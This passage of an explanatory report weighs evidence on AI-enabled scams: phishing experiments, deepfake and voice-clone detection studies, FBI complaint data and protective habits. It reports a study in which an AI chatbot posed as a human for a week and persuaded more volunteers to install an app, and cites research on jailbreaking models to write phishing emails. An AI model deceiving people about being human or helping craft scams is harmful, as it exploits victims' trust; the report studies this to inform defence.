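so either could really be up to 28 points better than the other. The 42-point gap between AI and the ordinary email is too large to be chance.

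That gap comes partly from research on the targets. The AI system had searched the web for each person's interests, projects and colleagues, while the ordinary email mentioned only a research seminar. The experts did as well as AI by sending their whole group a single email about a research project, even though they used far less information about each target. This makes little difference to a criminal, who gets the research almost free, but it means the experiment can't show that AI writes more persuasively than people.

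The research was accurate and useful for 88 percent of participants and produced an inaccurate profile for 4 percent. Such mistakes can help the recipient spot the scam. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) argues that an AI-written story still has to fit the recipient's working life and avoid details that expose it. A message congratulating someone on a job they left last year is more suspicious than one that mentions no job.

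The details seem to matter more than the prose. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and those that seemed more personalised also seemed less suspicious. The rank correlation was −0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The ratings measure participants' opinions of the emails rather than their decisions about what to do with them.

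*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* is a better test of the writing itself. In 2024, the security team at a large university sent phishing emails to 9,129 employees as a training exercise. GPT-4 wrote some of the emails and a communications professional wrote the others from the same instructions. The researchers made small changes to the professional's versions so that both had the same sender, subject, urgency and level of personal detail. The two versions were about equally effective. The recipients had not volunteered for a study on emails, which makes their behaviour more realistic, though the emails bypassed the university's spam filter.

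#### The test on older adults

In 2025, Heiding and two Reuters journalists tested AI-written emails on older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 108 volunteers, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could be from about 6 to 18 percent. The volunteers came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and some may have been more at ease online than most people their age.

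The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the scam harder to spot. The Reuters report, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, offers a rough benchmark instead: in tests that companies ran on their own employees, 5.8 percent of the scam emails worked. The older adults seem to have been fooled twice as often, but the 11 percent is a share of people, and each person received about 2.5 emails on average. The share of emails that worked was

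12 / 268 ≈ 4.5%

which is slightly below the benchmark. Employees and retired volunteers differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that the AI emails were weak. It does remove the apparent evidence that they were unusually strong, even though the reporters had picked the nine most promising emails out of several dozen.

Heiding and Lermen think their rate may be too low, because people who agree to join a study on emails are likely to be careful with them. This is a reasonable concern about most experiments of this kind.

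Clicking on a scam message is also only the first step toward losing money. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts for seniors and couldn't explain why, since he didn't need a discount. In a real scam, he would have lost money only if he had then entered his card details and his bank had let the charge through. The previous Christmas, he had given his card number to a scammer who claimed he owed a delivery fee, and his bank blocked the $200 charge.

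Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests. This probably changes little for short emails, because GPT-4 already wrote them about as well as a professional. It could matter more for finding accurate details about a target and for keeping a story consistent over many messages.

### Where the 51 percent figure comes from

AARP's cover story reports that in "a 2025 U.K. study", people could detect AI-generated images and voice clones only 51 percent of the time. The story doesn't name the study, but the figure, the date and a finding about older adults all match *As Good As A Coin Toss*, which Cooke, Edwards and colleagues first posted in March 2024 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025.

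In the experiment, 1,276 participants looked at images and videos and listened to recordings in a format that imitated a social media feed, then judged whether each item was authentic or AI-generated. They were right 51.2 percent of the time on average, which is barely better than guessing. Random guesses would be right about 50 percent of the time, whatever the mix of real and AI-generated items.

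The 51 percent covers real and AI items together, although AARP's wording suggests it is the share of AI items that people caught. Participants were right about 64.6 percent of the authentic items but only 38.8 percent of those with AI content. They tended to believe what they saw, judging 61 percent of the AI items to be real, almost as high a share as for the authentic items.

Accuracy varied slightly by media type, from 49.4 percent for images to 54.5 percent for video with sound. It was lower for images of faces (46.6 percent) than for images of landscapes (54.7 percent). Older people did worse, as AARP says, but age accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores.

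*As Good as a Coin Toss* used AI content that the public could make by early 2024. Tools have improved since, which should make AI content harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews earlier research that found lower detection rates for images from more advanced models. On the other hand, participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* couldn't read captions or comments, look up the source or check the claim elsewhere, whereas people who see a suspicious advertisement can do all of this if they think to.

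In a later study, *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that participants judged videos correctly 60 percent of the time, with AI clips from recent systems such as Google's Veo 3. This may not mean that people have got better at it. The clips showed historical scenes, films and nature, without imitating a social media feed, and may have been easier to judge. The study also has little bearing on fake videos of a trusted person.

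Such videos can convince even people who have met the person shown. In September 2025, David Amron, a surgeon in California, found a fake Facebook video of himself recommending a $50 cream for a condition he treats. Some of his patients bought the cream, according to AARP.

### Telling a voice clone from the real person

A voice clone is synthetic speech that AI makes to sound like a particular person. Someone who gets a call from a crying relative will probably ask whether it is really their relative, not whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested people on both questions in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

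Researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. Without mentioning AI, they played 304 listeners pairs of short clips and asked whether both came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener heard one person in 83 percent of the pairs. The figure was 100 percent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 percent for clips of two people with similar voices.

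The listeners didn't know the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. A mother who has heard her daughter's voice for decades might notice more. But the listeners were also calm and had nothing else to do, and Barrington and colleagues think people who aren't concentrating on the voice are easier to fool. Nobody can ethically reproduce the panic of a call like Brightwell's, so it is hard to know which effect is larger.

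A second group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 50 British listeners per experiment, who could hardly tell clones from real voices.

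The simplest way to compare such results is by how often listeners called each kind of voice human. If the two percentages are equal, listeners can't tell the voices apart, however suspicious or trusting they are.

| Test | Real voices called human | AI voices called human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67% | 39% | 28 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
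| Lavan and colleagues, AI voices not based on a particular person | 81% | 41% | 40 points |

Both teams used the same company's cloning service, but their recordings differed, which is one likely reason for the gap between 28 and 4 points. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and other noises from all the clips and chose real speakers who read without stumbling. Barrington and colleagues left such things in, and some of their speakers answered questions in their own words. Every listener correctly judged six of their clips, all of which were real and contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um" and "ah".

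Hesitations don't prove a speaker is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) put the same pauses and filler words into scam scripts for AI voices and human readers. Their 22 participants judged only 37.5 percent of the 16 clips correctly, often with moderate or high confidence. That score is oddly far below 50 percent, probably because the clips used only two human readers and two AI voices. If one of the readers sounded robotic, most participants would get several clips wrong for the same reason.

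#### More suspicion of real voices

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 experiment in which website visitors listened to clips and guessed which were fake. The new version had 1,768 participants and 138 speech systems, up from 472 and 13. Accuracy on fake clips hardly changed (72.9 percent in 2021 and 71.2 percent in 2026), but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent.

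Listeners have become worse at telling real voices from fake ones. The gap between the shares of real and fake voices they called human shrank from about 46 points to 35. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech but trust real speech less. Distrust alone can't explain the change, because it would also have led listeners to catch more fakes, and they didn't. The new fakes are the obvious cause, although the real recordings changed too. Fakes from commercial systems, which anyone can easily use, were the hardest to spot, and listeners caught only 61 percent of them.

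The participants chose to play a listening game that was designed to play difficult fakes more often than easy ones, so the exact percentages don't apply to phone calls. The rise in false alarms still matters, because the suspicion that makes someone hang up on a scammer may also make them hang up on their bank's real fraud department.

#### A synthetic voice is not proof of a scam

Always being able to tell AI voices from human ones would not be enough to recognise a scam. Every clip that Bhatti and colleagues played came from a scam script, and humans read half of them, so a listener who correctly identified those voices as human would still have been listening to a scam. Genuine companies also use AI voices for customer service.

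Ron O'Brien, a communications executive, told AARP about a fake job offer. He realised that he was exchanging messages with a chatbot, and then that the voice in a 30-minute phone interview was synthetic, but he carried on. He listened for mistakes and heard none. He became suspicious only when the supposed employer offered him a $300,000 job within days, which would have been just as suspicious from a human recruiter.

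### A week of chatting with an AI

A romance scam takes weeks of attention, which is expensive when people have to provide it. Besides interviewing insiders, Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work. They asked 22 volunteers to text with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers were told that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was human, and the other was an AI that posed as a human and made typing errors. Both followed a plan adapted from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

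On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more overall, a statistically significant difference, and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer called it "a very good listener".

With 22 volunteers, the gap in installations comes to about six people. The requests also differed, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and may work under threat of violence, so they could well do better.

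Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to an investment site, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over money. It is still good evidence that people can form a bond with an AI without knowing it is one, and that slow or lifeless replies are no longer a reliable sign of a scammer. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which have both since been replaced, so repeating it today might show a larger gap.

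### Better messages or more of them

AI could increase fraud losses even if it doesn't make scam messages more convincing. If a scammer sends 100,000 messages and 1 in 1,000 recipients pays, 100 people lose money.

| Change | Messages | Recipients who pay | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Twice as convincing | 100,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 200 |
| Ten times as many messages | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
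| Both | 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2,000 |

If a scammer sends 100,000 messages and 1 in 1,000 recipients pays, the scam has 100 victims. Doubling the success rate would add 100 more, while sending ten times as many messages would add 900. Even if the messages were worse and only 1 in 5,000 recipients paid, a million of them would produce 200 victims, as many as doubling the success rate would.

Sending texts was already cheap before AI, so the main limit on scammers was often the work of answering replies. If 10 in 1,000 recipients reply and each conversation takes half an hour, a million messages create 5,000 hours of work, more than two years of full-time work for one person. In one division of a scam compound that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87 percent of staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust. An AI that can chat convincingly removes much of that limit,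 though insiders said in 2024 and 2025 that forced labour was still cheaper.

AI can also automate research on targets. Scammers used to have to choose between sending one generic email to thousands of people and studying a few people closely. Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automating this work could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times as profitable. The estimate depends on assumptions about costs and how many clicks lead to a payment, but it is hard to dispute that automation makes phishing more profitable.

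Experiments are poorly suited to measuring these effects. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 people paying, and they can't take people's money. They can use much smaller groups if they count clicks instead, but that leaves out most of what happens between the first message and the payment.

### Worry about AI scams

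In an AARP poll, nearly nine in ten older adults said they were worried about AI-enabled scams. In a 2025 University of Michigan poll, only 6 percent of people aged 50 and over felt very confident that they could spot false information generated by AI. These figures measure worry and confidence, not how well people spot scams, though news stories often report them alongside experimental results. People can become more worried because of something they read, even if the scams they receive and their ability to recognise them haven't changed.

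People's opinion of their own ability is a poor guide to their test scores. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, participants who said they were highly familiar with AI-generated media scored 51.9 percent, and those who said they were unfamiliar with it scored 51.1 percent. In Müller and Choong's listening game, self-rated IT experts had a small but real advantage of about 4 points over everyone else.

Low confidence about AI does not necessarily contradict the high confidence about financial fraud that Fontes and colleagues found, because the two polls asked different age groups about different things. A person could also reasonably doubt that they would recognise a fake video of a politician, yet be sure they would never send gift cards to a tax inspector.

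## How much fraud involves AI

Criminals clearly use AI, but nobody has a reliable figure for the share of fraud that involves it. AI features in about 2 percent of the online crime complaints Americans made to the FBI in 2025 and, by one security company's count, in 82 percent of phishing emails. Both figures could be right because they measure different things.

### AI in the Consumer Reports survey

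CBS News opened its story on the survey by citing "new research" for the claim that fraud is soaring because of AI. Scripps News said the survey exposed why AI makes fraud harder to spot. The survey results support neither statement. None of the types of scam attempt in Consumer Reports' chart mentions AI. The item about a scammer posing as someone the respondent knows would cover both a voicemail in a cloned voice and a text typed by a human. The results on where the latest attempt began, how victims paid and whether criminals took over their accounts don't separate out AI either.

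Craig Newmark, founder of the classified advertising site craigslist and the online safety campaign Take9, contributed a comment describing scams as "rapidly evolving thanks to AI". Aspen Digital's web summary also mentions AI tools as context, but the publishers do not include AI among the four conditions they blame for the problem.

Experts told the CBS reporter that AI makes it easier to carry out scams that used to be costly or laborious. They may well be right, but a reader could easily mistake their explanation for a finding from the survey of 4,682 people.

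Adding a question about AI to the survey would not have helped much. Most people can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the answers would have measured how often people suspected it. Most of the field evidence has the same problem.

### The FBI's $893 million

The FBI put AI-related losses in 2025 at $893 million, from 22,364 complaints. It counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, and doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. This label is separate from the crime type, so an investment fraud complaint can also be AI-related.

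AI-related complaints made up a small share of the total, and a slightly larger share of the money:

22,364 / 1,008,597 ≈ 2.2%

$893 million / $20,877 million ≈ 4.3%

The average loss was about $39,900 per AI-related complaint and $20,700 per complaint overall. Most of the difference comes from investment fraud, which is unusually expensive and accounts for 19 percent of AI-related complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100.

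| Crime type | Reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

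These shares could be slightly low because the FBI breaks down only about $799 million of the AI-related losses by crime type. Even if the other $95 million all came from investment fraud, its AI-related share would rise only to 8.4 percent.

Calls in the cloned voice of a relative are probably the best-known AI scam, but they account for very little of the money lost to AI-related fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, less than 1 percent of the total.

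The FBI's figures can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing, because 2025 was the first year the agency used the label. AARP wrote that the FBI warns of skyrocketing AI scams, but that warning can't be based on a comparison of yearly complaints.

### Why victims may miss AI or wrongly suspect it

Someone scammed by a well-written text message can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations that each look different. Each victim sees only one, and it looks like an ordinary chat. Some victims never report the crime, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists embarrassment and fear of further harm among the reasons. It also notes that journalists and incident databases collect individual cases, but that comprehensive analysis is lacking.

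The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, citing $632 million in AI-related losses out of more than $8 billion in total investment losses. The FBI's claim is plausible, since every scam compound insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards described ChatGPT as part of their daily work. But the gap between the two figures doesn't show it, because they would be the same if AI had played no part in the other 93 percent of losses.

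The label can also include cases in which the criminal didn't use AI. In *The AI Deception Machine*, written testimony to the Senate Committee on Aging, Winters (2026) describes investment schemes that promise victims an AI system that will trade cryptocurrency for them. The system may not exist, but anyone who complains about the scheme will probably mention AI. In one 2023 campaign, scammers used deepfake videos of Elon Musk to advertise a fake trading platform called "Quantum AI". If they had promoted the same platform with a plain email, the complaint would still have mentioned AI.

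People may also mistake a human for a machine. In the voice test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners correctly identified 61 percent of the clones but also judged 33 percent of the real voices to be AI. Suppose that 5 of every 100 scam calls use a clone and that victims judge them equally well. Of the calls they thought were AI, the share that really were would be

(0.61 × 5) / (0.61 × 5 + 0.33 × 95) ≈ 9%

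Real victims don't have to judge whether every voice is AI, so they probably mistake human voices for AI less often than this. Still, when few scams involve AI, even a modest tendency to suspect it can produce more false reports than correct ones.

People aged 60 and over made 3,143 of the AI-related complaints. That is 1.6 percent of all their complaints, compared with 2.4 percent for everyone else. Older people may encounter fewer AI scams, or they may be less likely to recognise or mention AI, and the complaint data can't separate these explanations.

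#### An estimate of 1.24 million deepfake victims

An estimate can grow quickly when nobody knows how many cases involve AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that investment scams with deepfake images, video or voices took money from around 850,000 Americans in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. It starts from FBI complaints and cites the same 4.8 percent reporting rate as the FTC.

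At that reporting rate, 1.24 million victims would produce about 59,500 complaints. But the FBI received only 72,984 investment complaints of any kind in 2025, and 4,356 of them mentioned AI. The estimate therefore seems to count most investment fraud as deepfake fraud. Starting from the 4,356 complaints instead gives about 91,000 victims. According to the framework, nobody can tell exactly how many of the complaints fit its definition, which is reason enough not to quote the 1.24 million as a finding.

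### A 20-fold rise in reports of AI scams

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab examined 531,000 fraud reports, which AARP says came from its Fraud Watch Network Helpline and the Better Business Bureau's reporting website, Scam Tracker. Scams that victims identified as AI-enabled, for instance because of a realistic voice or video, increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025.

AARP's 20-fold rise is very large and, unlike the FBI's figure, covers more than one year. But AARP doesn't give the number of reports behind it. A rise from 2,000 reports to 40,000 would suggest that AI scams are much more common than a rise from 50 to 1,000 would, though both are 20-fold.

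The number of reports of all kinds was also growing. Scam Tracker received 146,000 in 2025, up 80 percent from 81,000 in 2024, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*. If the 20-fold rise is in the number of reports rather than their share of the total, this would account for some of it. Adjusting for that one year of growth leaves

20 / 1.8 ≈ 11

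so most of the rise would remain. This is only a rough adjustment, because it leaves out AARP's helpline and any growth between 2023 and 2024.

Growing awareness of AI is harder to adjust for. Both services rely on voluntary reports, and BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) covers submissions from businesses as well as consumers. In 2023, many people had never heard of voice cloning, so a grandmother who got a call from a crying "grandson" would have blamed an actor or a bad line. By 2025, she might have read several warnings about AI. Lisa Reppell, a co-author of the Microsoft analysis, told AARP that the increase coincides with the arrival of AI, but it also coincides with the arrival of news about AI. The actual number of AI scams has very probably risen, but the 20-fold increase is in how often victims identify them.

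Losses reported to Scam Tracker fell in 2025 even though the number of reports rose by 80 percent, so more reports don't necessarily mean more money lost.

The analysis also found that half of all scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 involved impostors. About 20,400 of these impostors posed as businesses or government agencies, and only 700 posed as family members. Family impersonation, with or without a cloned voice, therefore made up less than 2 percent of the helpline's scam reports.

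### Looking at messages and scammers instead of victims

Researchers can examine the messages instead of relying on victims. AARP cites a 2025 Columbia University study that found AI tools now generate half of all spam emails, and a report from the security company KnowBe4 that put the share for phishing emails at 82 percent.

These are shares of messages, not of money lost. In 2025, the FBI recorded $216 million in losses under phishing and spoofing, about 1 percent of all reported losses. Even if AI wrote 82 percent of the emails and those emails caused 82 percent of the phishing and spoofing losses, they would account for less than 1 percent of the total. This calculation understates the importance of phishing, because a stolen password can lead to a larger theft that the FBI records under another crime type. But it shows how AI could write a large share of emails while AI-related losses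 remain a small share of the total.

AI can also write a scam message without making it more effective. If a scammer asks a chatbot for a fake parcel notice instead of copying last year's, the new notice counts as AI-generated but may fool no more people than the old one. Microsoft (2026) describes emails that pose as internal messages from a company's executives. The technique is old, but AI has helped criminals improve their templates and tailor emails to recipients. Many criminals still don't seem to tailor their emails. In a separate count, Microsoft found about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in one quarter, mostly "low-effort, generic outreach messages".

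Observing scammers gives more direct evidence than relying on victims' guesses about whether AI was used. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the security company Pindrop, told AARP that his team had listened in on a West African scam call centre for years. In 2024, he said, AI voices replaced those of 12 employees. This is a single call centre, and Pindrop has a commercial interest in the subject.

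Scammers' spending on advertising suggests that complaints miss a good deal of AI fraud. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in October 2025 that scam advertisers had paid Meta $49 million to run deepfake videos of politicians promoting fake stimulus cheques, benefit cards and the like. The advertisers probably expected to earn more than they spent, yet victims reported only $7.1 million in losses to the FBI from AI-related government impersonation in 2025. The two amounts may cover different periods, and the FBI could have recorded some of these scams under other crime types.

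When companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic find a scammer using one of their models, they can read the scammer's requests, which victims can't see. These requests can show that criminals use AI for a particular task, such as translating messages or inventing a dating profile. The companies can't determine from such cases what share of fraud involves AI, because each company sees only its own users, catches only some of the criminals among them, and usually doesn't know which targets paid. It also can't see what scammers do with models they run on their own computers.

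### Did AI cause the rise in losses?

Ben Winters, the director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, wrote in testimony submitted to the Senate committee in July 2026 that scam losses had "absolutely exploded since Generative AI became commercially available at the end of 2023". He called AI "not the sole cause" and compared it to kerosene on a fire that was already burning.

As evidence, he cites losses reported to the FBI, which start well before that date. The 2019 figure comes from his testimony, and the later figures are in the FBI report.

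| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | – |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew fastest in percentage terms in 2021 and 2022, before almost anyone had access to a tool like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. They grew by about 37 percent a year from 2019 to 2023 and by 29 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. But the average annual increase in dollars was larger in the second period, at $4.2 billion compared with about $2.3 billion in the first.

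Whether AI added anything therefore depends on how losses would have grown without it. If they had kept growing at the earlier percentage rate, they would have reached

$12.5 billion × 1.375² ≈ $23.6 billion

in 2025, which is $2.7 billion more than the actual figure. If they had kept rising by the earlier dollar amount, they would have reached only $17 billion, leaving $3.9 billion for AI or something else to explain. Neither assumption is obviously better, so the yearly totals can't settle the question. Dating the change to the end of 2022 instead doesn't help Winters, because growth was 43 percent a year in the three years before and 27 percent a year in the three years after.

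Losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses from AI-related complaints, it would explain only 11 percent of that rise. To explain all of it, AI fraud would have to be more than nine times as large as the complaints indicate. This is possible, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, but nobody has shown it.

#### Which scams grew

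Winters's stronger argument is that the types of scam that are growing are ones that AI makes easier. Losses to government impersonation, for example, doubled between 2023 and 2025, but nearly all of that increase came in 2025. Losses rose by only 3 percent in 2024, when cheap AI tools were already widely available, and fewer than 1 percent of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI.

Only some of the crimes that AI should make easier have grown much. Business email compromise depends on convincing written messages, and experiments suggest that AI writes these about as well as professionals do. Yet losses from it rose by only 3 percent in two years, according to the FBI. Phishing complaints fell by 36 percent. Better email filters or staff training could have hidden an effect of AI, and people may have stopped bothering to report phishing.

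Investment fraud accounts for nearly half of the rise in losses since 2023. It also has the highest AI-related share of the large crime types, so any substantial effect AI has had on total losses is probably in this category.

#### Other causes of the rise

Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, 54 percent of all reported losses. Among people aged 60 and over, these losses rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025. Cryptocurrency lets a scammer abroad receive a very large payment that no bank can reverse, which helps explain why losses have grown so much. Between 2020 and 2025, the average loss per complaint to the FBI nearly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700, while the number of complaints rose by only 27 percent. If AI had mainly helped criminals send more messages, the number of complaints should have risen more.

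**Organised scam compounds** also became important before generative AI did. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to these operations in Southeast Asia. AARP dates the growth of these scams to the pandemic, which fits the jump in losses in 2021 and 2022 much better than the rise of generative AI does. AARP also reports that the scam centres have since spread to countries including the United Arab Emirates.

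The evidence on **leaked data and instant payments** is thinner. Complaints about personal data breaches rose by 21 percent between 2023 and 2025, much less than total losses did, but criminals can use leaked data for years. Fast transfers leave banks and police less time to step in. In some account takeovers, criminals make 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once. However, the FBI received only about 4,700 account takeover complaints in 2025, with losses of $360 million. Winters includes data brokers and payment platforms in what he calls the "scam stack", along with mass texting, caller ID spoofing, advertising platforms and slow reporting systems.

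AI and these other causes can contribute to the same loss. A scammer might buy a man's phone number from a leaked file, use a chatbot to translate messages to him, employ a trafficked worker to win his trust and take $100,000 from him in cryptocurrency. The scam might have failed without any one of these, so each could be responsible for the full $100,000. Such overlap is common, since cryptocurrency featured in 74 percent of AI-related losses in the FBI's data. The percentage of losses caused by AI and the percentage caused by cryptocurrency can therefore add up to well over 100.

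AI seems to have added to a rise in fraud that other causes began. This roughly fits Winters's comparison with kerosene, but not his claim about when losses exploded.

### What data would separate the causes

The simplest improvement would be to investigate a random sample of fraud cases instead of counting those that mention AI. For each case, investigators would examine the messages and recordings and note whether the scammer used AI, what for, and how they could tell. If the true share were around 10 percent, about 860 cases would be enough to estimate it to within 2 points:

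1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 860

Some cases would remain unclear, because a short text often doesn't show whether a person or AI wrote it. Records that police seize from scam compounds would help with these. Repeating the exercise every year would show a trend, which the FBI's new label can't yet show. According to AARP, the FTC's fraud reports don't separate AI fraud from other types.

Even if researchers knew how often scammers use AI, they would not know how much it helps them. To measure that, they would need to compare similar operations that adopted AI at different times. If one division of a scam compound started using a chatbot in January and another in July, researchers could use the compound's chat logs and payment records from the months between to check whether the first division reached more people, persuaded a larger share of them to pay, or took more from each. Both divisions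 would have had the same access to cryptocurrency and leaked data, so those would not explain a difference between them.

Comparing losses across languages could also help show whether AI contributed to the rise in fraud. Before chatbots, scammers needed workers who could write well in their targets' language. If AI translation matters, losses should have grown fastest among speakers of languages that few scammers knew. A rise driven by cryptocurrency should instead have been largest where people could most easily buy coins.

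## What protects people, and who should stop scams

In spring 2026, 69 percent of adults told Consumer Reports that they inspect links in texts and emails before clicking. Sixty percent use multi-factor authentication, and 48 percent have turned on automatic software updates. These habits make it harder for a criminal to break into an account or device, but they do little to protect someone who believes the criminal's story and wants to pay.

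The 60 percent who use multi-factor authentication is well below the 77 percent who did in 2022. People probably haven't stopped using it, since many companies now turn it on by default. A change in the survey question more likely explains the drop, as with scam encounters.

| Habit | What it blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting links | Copies of a real website at an unrelated address | Lookalike addresses, messages without links, phone calls |
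| Multi-factor authentication | Logins with a stolen password | A victim who gives the code to a caller or a fake site |
| Automatic updates | Malicious software that exploits a flaw the maker has fixed | Programs the victim installs at a scammer's request |

Inspecting a link helps only if people know what to look for. *Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, quotes a participant who checked a link to westernunion-pay.com and trusted it because it contained the company's name and began with "https". The real address is westernunion.com. "Https" means only that outsiders can't read the data sent between the visitor and the site, and scammers can set that up for free.

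Multi-factor authentication is very useful against leaked passwords, because a criminal who buys one still needs the code from the owner's phone. The criminal can get the code by calling the owner and asking for it, or by building a fake login page that passes the password and code to the real site within seconds. Passkeys, which replace the password with a secret stored on the owner's device, prevent the fake login page from working because the device won't use a passkey on the wrong site.

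Most of the money is lost in ways other than account takeovers. Victims sent the money themselves in about half of the scams in Gallup's survey, and the investment fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 were about 24 times their reported losses to account takeovers. Someone can have a passkey and a fully updated phone and still send $50,000 to a fake trading site.

### Calling back on a known number

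A better defence against a convincing story is to check it in a way the scammer can't control. Suppose a retired man answers a call that shows his granddaughter's number. A young woman, crying, says she caused a car accident and is at a police station. Then a man claiming to be her lawyer asks for $9,000 in cash for bail. He says a courier will collect it at three o'clock and the judge has forbidden anyone to discuss the case.

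Nothing the grandfather can check during the call will expose the lie. The voice may be a clone, the number on the screen is fake, and the "lawyer" has an answer to every question. But if he hangs up and dials his granddaughter's number from his own contacts, he reaches her real phone, because faking caller ID changes what an incoming call displays and doesn't redirect calls to the real number. When she answers from work, he learns that the call was a scam.

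If she doesn't answer, he should ignore the order to keep the case secret and call someone who would know where she is, such as her mother or flatmate. Scammers may say the police took her phone or it broke in the crash, which makes an unanswered call seem to confirm the story. Even then, waiting an hour is much safer than giving cash to a stranger.

The number has to come from somewhere other than the call. If the young woman had said she was using a new phone, calling the number she gave would only have reached her again. For a bank, the number on the back of the card works.

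Calling back is less useful when the scammer has invented the person or business. A woman who has met her boyfriend only online has only the number he gave her, and a fake shop may answer its own phone. In those cases, it makes more sense to ask a friend or relative who hasn't been part of the conversation.

People also have to remember this advice while they are frightened. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) points out that scammers create fear, excitement or greed because people in those states make impulsive decisions. The paper found limited direct evidence that general awareness campaigns work, partly because organisers often don't measure whether people behave differently afterwards.

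### A trial that tracked repeat victims

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did measure behaviour, conducted with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail. Inspectors intercept mail addressed to scammers, such as payments to claim a fake lottery prize. They eventually return it with a yellow return-to-sender sticker but no explanation, so victims may not learn that it was a scam.

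The researchers randomly assigned the victims' addresses to groups. Some received an official letter on how to recognise scams. Others received a series of mailings that encouraged them to become "fraud fighters" who resist scams and report them. A control group got only the returned envelope. For four months, the inspectors watched whether the same households responded to mail scams again.

The fraud fighter mailings reduced repeat victimisation by five percentage points. Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, give the relative reduction as 22 percent. Together, the two figures imply that about 23 percent of the control group fell for another scam:

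5 / 0.22 ≈ 23

The rate among households that received the mailings was therefore about 18 percent, which means one fewer repeat victim for every 20 households. Given 2,253 participants and a p-value of 0.029, the true reduction could be from about 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a cheap campaign can help people who have recently paid a mail scammer, but weaker evidence that it can help anyone else. The inspectors couldn't see whether the same people lost money by phone or online, and the result is measured in households instead of dollars. Langton and DeLiema suspect that such campaigns may work best through the same channel as the scam, with texts about text scams and emails about phishing.

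### Training at work

Employers usually measure how many of their staff click on a fake phishing email, and they show a page of advice to anyone who does. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 such campaigns that a large university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one email, and had therefore seen the advice, clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who hadn't clicked.

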